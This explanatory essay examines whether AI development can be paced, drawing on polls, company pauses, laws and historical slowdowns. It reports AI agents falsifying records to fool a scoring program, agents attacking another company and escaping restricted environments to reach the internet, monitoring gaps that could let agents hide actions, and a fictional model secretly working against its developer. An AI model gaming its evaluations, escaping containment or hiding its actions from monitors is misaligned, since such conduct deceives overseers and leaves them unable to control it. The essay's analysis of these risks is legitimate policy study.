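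How frightening the incident is depends partly on whom the agents were trying to deceive. They falsified parts of about 7% of the records that METR studied, but only in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people; they were trying to fool a scoring program. His colleague at METR, Cotra (2026), is less reassured in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, because the same techniques would alter records that people read. She writes that, compared with the cheating AI developers had reported six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal impression, and it reflects how badly the agents behaved more than how much damage they could do.

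Several people cited the incident when they later called for AI to slow down or for new laws:

- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. Lieu said that the country needed it to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Sam Altman called it the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, and OpenAI paused some of its training.
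- The lead sponsors of three state AI laws called it a "warning shot to us all" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September. They urged companies to pace the frontier together.
- Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

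Stein-Perlman's fear does not seem to have come true here, at least in public. The agents showed impressive abilities, but the people who responded mostly talked about danger. It probably helped that the attackers were a company's own agents, because nobody could blame terrorists or China. But a military official who wanted a swarm like that for his own country would have had little reason to say so, so the public record may leave out some of the excitement.

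### What AI company staff asked for

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement doesn't mention the breach, and gathering so many senior signatures probably took more than a week, so the breach may have added to the statement's support without being the reason it was written. More than 1,200 people had signed within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

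The signatories asked for tools to pace AI, not for anyone to slow down yet, so people with quite different opinions could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world might soon want to act urgently. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

Support was strongest among senior leaders. Besides Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, the signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a count from the first evening, when 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%) had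 signed. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

These percentages are rough, and the other 90% or more did not necessarily disagree. Many employees may not have seen the statement before it came out, or may do work unrelated to AI research. Still, only a small minority of staff signed a mild request that their own chief executives supported. Far fewer might sign a demand that their company stop training a model, since stopping could lower the value of their stock. Zvi also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. If a company's staff aren't worried, they won't pressure its leaders to slow down, and that one company may cause a joint slowdown to fail.

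Some critics thought the statement was too soft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to its opening claim that a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Zvi agrees that the danger is greater than the statement suggests, but thinks stronger wording would have lost it signatures. The mild version still helps companies see that their rivals are worried too, which gives them more reason to expect those rivals to join a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge of the possible need to coordinate.

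Surveys of the wider research community are less useful. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and experts who agree on the principle can still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough. In 2026, METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds, and Anthropic continued its research.

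### What the public wants

Most Americans already wanted slower AI in 2023, when models could do far less. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Later polls also found large majorities for caution, though each offered people a different choice:

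| Poll | People asked | Choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | American adults | AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed, or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |

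The first row comes from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, the second from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and the third from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The questions differ so much that comparing these figures shows little about whether support has grown or shrunk. Few people would choose to rush and make mistakes, so the 77% is unsurprising. A voter can also support "careful" development, as Fox put it, without accepting any delay. The AP-NORC question is the most neutral of the three, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want the government to slow it.

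Most people still seem to favor caution when a poll mentions China. Fox's respondents chose care over staying ahead of China by about four to one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But none of the reported results compares the same question with and without China, so we can't tell how much mentioning China reduces support for caution.

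In a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, people generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. The United States can do both only if it has a large enough lead or China slows too. A politician could therefore cite the survey for or against a slowdown, depending on which goal voters would give up first.

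The polls are weaker evidence of what people would give up to slow AI. The only downside included in the Harris question is slower progress, and none of the questions covers whether people would accept a later cure for a disease, a smaller pension or the loss of an AI tool they use at work. Such losses could change some minds. Most people in the CBS survey expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57% of people called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

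In the same poll, about 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A third is a large share, but politicians can respond to the two more common fears with better cybersecurity and help for workers, neither of which requires anyone to train models more slowly.

The biggest change since 2023 is in how much the issue matters to people when they vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in the exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two, so a voter angry only about electricity bills would have said yes, and one who wanted more data centres might have too.

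Advocates of AI safety have read the election more confidently. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that 81% of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. This is weak evidence of support for a slowdown, because a candidate can support AI safety without wanting to slow AI progress, and hardly anyone would say they oppose AI safety.

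### From concern to law

More than three years after 72% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll said they wanted slower AI, no federal law limits how fast an American company can develop it. The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a kill switch bill quickly in the Senate in September, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. The House then left for seven weeks to campaign.

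The Sanders and Casar bill is in committee too. The pause it proposes would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants Democrats to put the bill at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

Even legislators who agree that AI is urgent have other interests to protect. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, though they may have had many other reasons.

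Congress has moved faster on the more familiar problem of electricity costs. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Senators of both parties could support it easily because constituents complain about their electricity bills and the remedy doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous AI is. Public anger evidently does lead Congress to act when voters can identify the harm and legislators know how to reduce it, but voters who want slower AI have not yet offered legislators anything as simple.

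The companies have responded more quickly than Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. These promises should make it easier to check whether a company is slowing down, but they don't oblige it to slow down.

Investors have responded least to the growing awareness of risk. Anthropic told investors in its filing that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity, and they bought its shares at a price valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Some probably did not believe the warning, while others may have believed it and reasoned that selling their shares would not make anyone safer.

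### Whether concern will last

The public's concern has not faded so far, but urgency fades faster. In the Fox poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven percentage points more than two years earlier. Lieu and Moran took two days to introduce their bill, but four months later their colleagues had not voted on it. Lieu said Congress could still pass it before the session ends, Broadband Breakfast reported.

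Concern is also becoming somewhat partisan. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in the CBS survey, opinions did not closely follow party. Many Republicans are still worried, and few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI.

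A wider split would make legislation much harder to pass, because the new Congress needs Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and many more to override a veto. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won. Carlsmith, who thinks the world should at least prepare to restrain AI, warns that badly designed efforts could cause a backlash or divide people further without making anyone safer. A bill that frightened Republican voters about their jobs or China could have these effects even if it never passed.

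People who think the danger is hype can easily answer most warnings by saying that nothing terrible has happened. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. False alarms could strengthen this reply. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and Giella reports that they increased concern about AI. The Trump administration insists that the outages were not linked. If AI turns out not to have caused them, people who blamed it may find it harder to persuade others next time.

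The best reason for hope is that political will can change abruptly. Carlsmith thinks this might happen as AI starts to transform the world, and he sees many precedents for efforts on the scale a slowdown would need. Altman's change of tone supports this view on a small scale. In 2023 he told journalists that people in democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success, but within days of one breach in 2026 he was talking about pacing. Carlsmith adds, however, that even politicians determined to act would face serious barriers. They would still have to check compliance and deal with countries that were less afraid.

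A sudden change of mind also needs a cause, and Cotra doubts the world will get another warning as clear as the one in July. The agents left plenty of evidence then because they were mostly trying to fool a program and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents could hide the evidence, and companies could fix the visible symptoms but not the cause. In August, she thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. If she is right, the danger could grow while the public sees less evidence of it.

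## What did companies' own pauses in 2026 show?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise to pause. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules dating from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version has no such general commitment. Anthropic had talked about danger more than most companies, yet it gave up its firmest promise as its models approached the levels the promise covered, as one would expect if slowing gets harder over time.

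Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) added that the evidence of danger had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, and said that one company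 might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

A company has an interest in finding good reasons to drop a burdensome promise. But Anthropic's reasons match pressures that other developers also face, and the problem with the laboratory trial would exist even if Anthropic had no rivals.

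Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument. It will then match their level of safety before going further.

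Neither situation seems likely to arise often. The median lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been about seven weeks, and companies know little about each other's precautions. In November, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the original promise was never strong evidence that Anthropic would pause while its rivals continued.

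Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. It had described the abilities that would require fourth-level safeguards, but not the detailed tests meant to warn of those abilities. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced the 2023 text.

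### What stopped and what continued

Later in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work, although no law required it.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | For how long | What prompted it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run; much work on Astra | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Mainly OpenAI |
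| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Customers' access to released models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Mainly OpenAI; outside evaluators had not verified later fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Work on other models | Open-ended when announced | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
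| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Other training, customer products | Several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models | At least six weeks | No particular incident | Evaluators inside the company, if shown its plans |
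| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successors | Research with older models | 14 days for each such model | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Evaluators with records of internal use |

A test result, as well as an accident, prompted OpenAI's first slowdown. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A voluntary commitment therefore led OpenAI to slow down, six months after Anthropic had weakened its own commitment.

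Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued throughout.

The slowdown announced on 7 August delayed Astra's release by five weeks at most. By 11 September, so many customers were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

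The September pause was shorter but covered more of OpenAI's frontier research. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. Eleven days was evidently enough to find and repair some serious weaknesses, but repairing a computer network is much easier than learning to align a model.

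At about the same time, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is probably the clearest case of a company giving up revenue, because the model was almost ready to sell. OpenAI still released a flagship model by the middle of November.

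Anthropic's November delay had a different cause. Amodei said its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not to respond to any specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The reassignment is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more than to look careful, since it could have announced a delay without moving anyone, but outsiders can't easily check what those staff are doing now.

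Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company's existing models remain on sale.

In June the Trump administration had Anthropic take Claude Fable 5, a model customers were already using, offline because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the shutdown, argues that Anthropic could not fix the problem as officials demanded, because a model that can write secure code can also find weaknesses in code. None of the companies' voluntary pauses withdrew a model already in use. They mostly affected unreleased models, on which nobody yet depended.

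### What a 14-day wait does

Of these measures, only Anthropic's 14-day rule applies repeatedly. It gives the company time to examine a new model before that model influences the next one.

The delay from waiting 14 days to use a new model depends on how much better it is at research than the old one. If the new model would let Anthropic's researchers work 20% faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days, so waiting would delay them by about 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delay would be seven days. The delay can never exceed 14 days for each new model, however much it speeds up research.

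The rule therefore hardly slows progress while AI helps only moderately, but slows it more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger or new models arrive more often. With a new model every three months, a 14-day wait adds at most about 16% to the time between models. If AI research became so fast that a successor took only two weeks to build, the same wait could nearly double that time. But two weeks might not be long enough to examine such a model properly, particularly if it could detect when people were testing it.

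To verify compliance, an evaluator would need records of who used the new model and for what. They would also need to know what counts as a model that "advances the frontier" and when its training ended. The wait would achieve much less if researchers could use a nearly finished version.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. It had a reason to emphasise this disadvantage, because it was arguing for shared standards that would protect careful companies from losing ground. It did give a figure for August, when monitoring its models more thoroughly took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a demand that continues after a pause ends.

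Rankings offer some support. In the third week of November, no OpenAI model was in Arena's overall top ten. The pause may have contributed, but so may the shelved release, or OpenAI may have concentrated on abilities that Arena's users don't notice.

Scripps News reported that Amodei called Anthropic's own delays "costly". Anthropic's market value had fallen to around $1.3 trillion, from about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. This fall shouldn't be attributed to the pause, because the article giving the lower figure was published at the same time as the news of the delay, and other AI shares had been falling too.

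For comparison, in February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff feared that the soon to be released Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts that Amodei delayed the release by almost a week for tests while he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision painful. The tests showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared.

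In November 2026, Anthropic accepted a delay at least six times as long as the one in 2025, even though the company was worth about 20 times as much. Higher stakes therefore don't rule out every slowdown. But the 2025 delay held back a finished product, while the 2026 delay affected a model Anthropic hadn't started training, so any lost sales were months away.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was less than a quarter of the median seven-week lead, while Anthropic's six-week pause would use up most of it. None of the companies has yet shown that it will stay paused after a rival has clearly overtaken it.

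### What rivals did

No rival announced a matching halt on the day Anthropic's delay became public. OpenAI published its post on human control that day, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but announced no new pause in it. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position" for him because he loves technological acceleration, NDTV Profit (2026) reports. His change of mind could matter later, but a company gives up much less by making a general call for limits than by delaying a model.

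OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, but it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026). Siddiqui reports that Altman had talked to his staff in September about a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, but agreement among the companies looked doubtful.

Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI paused, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. According to an unconfirmed report, Google's share of combined spending on Google and Anthropic models rose from about 32% to 51.5% on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Even if the figure is right, it covers one day on one platform and doesn't show that Anthropic's delay caused the change. Anthropic's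 existing models stayed available, so customers had little reason to leave over a model it hadn't started training. A new model from Google is a more likely explanation.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good behaviour. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. But letting evaluators in doesn't put a company behind its competitors, so this isn't evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

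thezvi has a more basic objection. Amodei concedes that being ahead helps Anthropic influence its rivals but also speeds up the field. If its safety standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, other companies could copy them and everyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Why did the companies pause?

The most hopeful explanation for the pauses is that fear of AI overcame commercial pressure. The order of events at OpenAI supports this, since the company paused after its agents had attacked another company and again after a model had reached the internet. But these were emergencies in its own systems, and almost any company would pause after one, whatever it thought about the long-term risks. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that general concern about AI can be enough to slow a company down, because no new accident forced it to act.

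In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) writes that cynics might explain the pauses as attempts to keep competitors out, control spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing power. He also allows that the companies may truly be afraid of what they are seeing.

OpenAI was so short of chips in September that it was turning away subscribers, and Anthropic was short of them too. A company gives up less by pausing when it can use the freed chips to serve waiting customers, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI used scarce computing power for monitoring or shelved a model it could have sold.

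The stock market explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company sold its shares, too late to help that sale. A reputation for caution could still help the company raise money later and deal with regulators. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, so it had a similar reason to look responsible.

Even if the companies were sincere, the pauses may have been too small to matter. Suppose a pause stopped all of a company's progress, and that the length of task its models can complete would otherwise double every four months. After 11 days, its models would handle tasks about 6% shorter than they would have without the pause. After six weeks, the difference would be about 21%. The real pauses were partial, so they probably made less difference. The uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than these differences, so public tests are unlikely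 to detect either pause.

Better records could help tell some of these explanations apart, especially training schedules from before each decision. If Anthropic's chips or data wouldn't have been ready until January anyway, it gave up nothing by delaying six weeks. Records of chip use would show whether the companies moved the freed chips to safety research, paying customers or other work on capabilities. Board papers could show when Anthropic decided on the delay and whether its directors discussed the listing.

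Outsiders still have little of this information. In August OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this. thezvi adds that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because developers want to protect trade secrets.

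Anthropic delayed its next model to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If that work is unfinished when the six weeks end in January, and Google or OpenAI has moved ahead, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety goals and its competitive position. A second delay then would be much stronger evidence than the first that awareness of risk can outweigh competition.

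## Is it better to slow early, to slow late, or to prepare first?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

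People who try to slow AI early have to persuade others before there is much evidence of harm, but if they wait for the evidence, they have to overcome commercial pressure and rivalry, and may have too little time left. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, and advised societies to favour technologies and policies they could still correct after discovering a mistake.

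### Four earlier slowdowns

In July 1974, a group of scientists led by biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which moved genes between organisms. They feared that the altered organisms might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and later loosened them when the feared harms did not appear.

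The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. A 1963 treaty ended the three countries' tests in the atmosphere, but they kept testing underground and improving their weapons.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, had been on sale for more than 40 years when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve production. Five years later, rich countries agreed to end it almost completely by 1996.

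In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, once it had a process for reviewing such experiments.

| Case | Commercial value at the time | Who had to comply | Awareness of harm | How others could check | Outcome |
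|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very little | A few specialised laboratories | High among the scientists themselves | Colleagues, journals and funders | Pause held, then work resumed under rules |
| Nuclear tests | Little, but great military value | Three governments at first | High, because fallout had reached people's food | Instruments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad | Pause collapsed, then a partial ban lasted |
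| CFCs | Moderate | A few large producers and, eventually, every country | High, especially after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 | Measurements of the atmosphere | Near-total phase-out |
| Gain-of-function research | Very little | Laboratories with US federal funding | High among specialists, but they disagreed | Grant records | Pause of three years, then case-by-case review |

The recombinant DNA pause fits Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists acted before an industry had formed. The CFC case fits it much less well. CFCs were well established when countries agreed to phase them out, but their makers could develop and sell substitutes. The largest producer, DuPont, earned only a small part of its revenue from CFCs. Late control can evidently work when people can replace what they give up.

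AI companies have no such easy replacement. Anthropic earns almost all its money from the kind of product a slowdown would restrict. One possible substitute is "tool AI", systems without the combination of broad ability and independence that makes powerful AI dangerous. Carlsmith thinks these could provide many of the same benefits, but he expects that settling for them would mean giving up more than their supporters hope.

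AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear tests or CFCs, because a training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. In military value it most resembles nuclear weapons, and governments gave up only the nuclear tests that rivals could easily detect and that underground tests could replace. Four cases can't establish a general rule, particularly since people are more likely to remember slowdowns that happened than ones that nobody managed to arrange.

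### The case for slowing early

Supporters of an early slowdown think slowing AI gets harder with every year of waiting. The payments Anthropic cannot avoid grew more than sevenfold in 2026. Laws take years to put in place, and the chips inspectors would need to find are spreading. A government that starts now would face less resistance than one that starts in two years, and would have more time to correct a badly written rule.

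Waiting for clearer evidence could also fail. If more capable agents learn to hide what they do, as Cotra fears, the clearest warning may already have come.

Some dangers grow well before powerful AI arrives. Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe plausibly rises as AI gives more people the skills to cause one. During a late pause, the world would remain exposed to that higher risk, which he considers a reason to pause earlier if there is going to be a pause.

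An early stop might also change what other people are willing to do. When a company warns about AI while building it, sceptics reply that it can't be worried. They would find it much harder to dismiss a company that gave up its place at the frontier. A government that had restricted its own developers could more credibly ask other governments to do the same. Rivals might also progress more slowly than expected without a leader to learn from. But these effects are hard to predict, and a company that relied on them would be risking its position.

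The best-known attempt at an early slowdown failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. The companies had far less revenue to lose in 2023 than they do now, but weak commercial pressure was clearly not enough to make them slow down while few people with power over them were frightened.

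### The case for slowing late

Amodei says slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could learn so little from the models. Others argue that an early slowdown would have done more harm than good by making a later one harder.

Stein-Perlman made this argument in 2023, in an assessment of several ways to slow AI:

- If one careful leading company slowed immediately, it would become irrelevant, and less careful companies would build the dangerous systems.
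- If all the leading companies slowed immediately, they would use up the lead they needed for slowing later.
- If the United States alone imposed a short moratorium, progress would speed up for a while when it ended. More developers would then be near the frontier, and more of them would be outside the country.
- If all the leading companies slowed together in the late period, they would add time when it was worth most.

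He favoured a strong global treaty whatever its timing, but warned that if it collapsed, progress could be faster and spread among more developers than if nobody had signed it.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, worried that attempts to slow AI would mostly burden careful developers. If public concern led to limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, a company that dismisses the idea could claim that it only makes powerful tools, and carry on. A rule that applies to every model above a measured level of capability or computing power would largely avoid this problem, but a voluntary pause would not.

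Grace's list of objections includes a more extreme version of the case for waiting. If safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, perhaps developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can and then stop. To do this, they would need to know where the danger begins and be able to stop in time.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, illustrates a late slowdown. In one of its two endings, the leading American company discovers that its best model is probably working against it. A committee of company leaders and officials votes to stop using the model, and the company returns to an older one whose reasoning people can read. The company can do this partly because the government gives it computing power taken from its American rivals. The slowdown therefore depends on both a drastic concentration of power and evidence of misalignment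 that convinces the committee in time.

The biggest weakness in the case for slowing late is that a late slowdown might be impossible. Stein-Perlman assessed how much good each kind of slowdown would do, but deliberately set aside which kinds were achievable. His preference for preserving the leaders' advantage also assumed that they were unusually careful, which is harder to believe after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The leaders' median lead is also only about seven weeks, so they have little advantage to preserve.

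People who wanted to wait to slow AI in 2023 may reasonably want to slow it now, as Amodei does. Stein-Perlman thought he could recognise the late period about a year in advance, when models came close to having dangerous abilities.

### How a pause could build an overhang

Shah's other objection was that slowing AI could create an *overhang*, meaning unused capacity that allows fast progress once a limit is lifted. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for the largest training runs normally quadruples every year, while better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Together they multiply what a training run can achieve by 12 a year. A two-year pause might then work out as follows:

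1. A government bans larger training runs but lets companies keep buying chips and studying methods.
2. After two years, the companies have 16 times as much computing power available for a single run.
3. Small experiments have improved their methods ninefold.
4. The government lifts the ban, and the first new run can use 144 times as much effective computing power as the last one before the pause.
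5. The resulting model skips the intermediate models that researchers would otherwise have studied and that society would have had time to adapt to.

In this extreme case, the pause barely delays the arrival of powerful AI, and it replaces two years of gradual progress with one jump.

The jump could be much smaller. A company that can't train larger models has less reason to buy chips, and researchers who run fewer experiments find better methods more slowly. If available computing power and efficiency each grew by only 50% a year during the pause, the jump would be about fivefold, which equals roughly eight months of normal progress and would leave the other 16 months of the delay intact.

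An overhang is probably a proportionally bigger problem for a short pause than for a long one. Companies order chips and data centres years ahead, so deliveries would continue through a pause of a few months. Using the new chips to serve customers wouldn't remove the overhang, because companies could switch them to training when the pause ended. During a pause of several years, though, companies could cancel orders and chip makers could stop expanding.

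A government can also design a pause to leave less of an overhang. It could limit a company's total computing power, not just its largest training run, and then raise the limit in small steps so that developers still had to build and study intermediate models. This fits Carlsmith's view of restraint, since he would rather have limits that apply again at each new level of capability and thinks it is misleading to imagine one big pause followed by a return to the old race.

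### The case for preparing first

Carlsmith wants to build the ability to restrain AI without committing to use it yet, which he calls "building the brakes". This means creating legal powers, training inspectors, finding out where the chips are, and agreeing on what evidence should be grounds for stopping a project or letting it continue.

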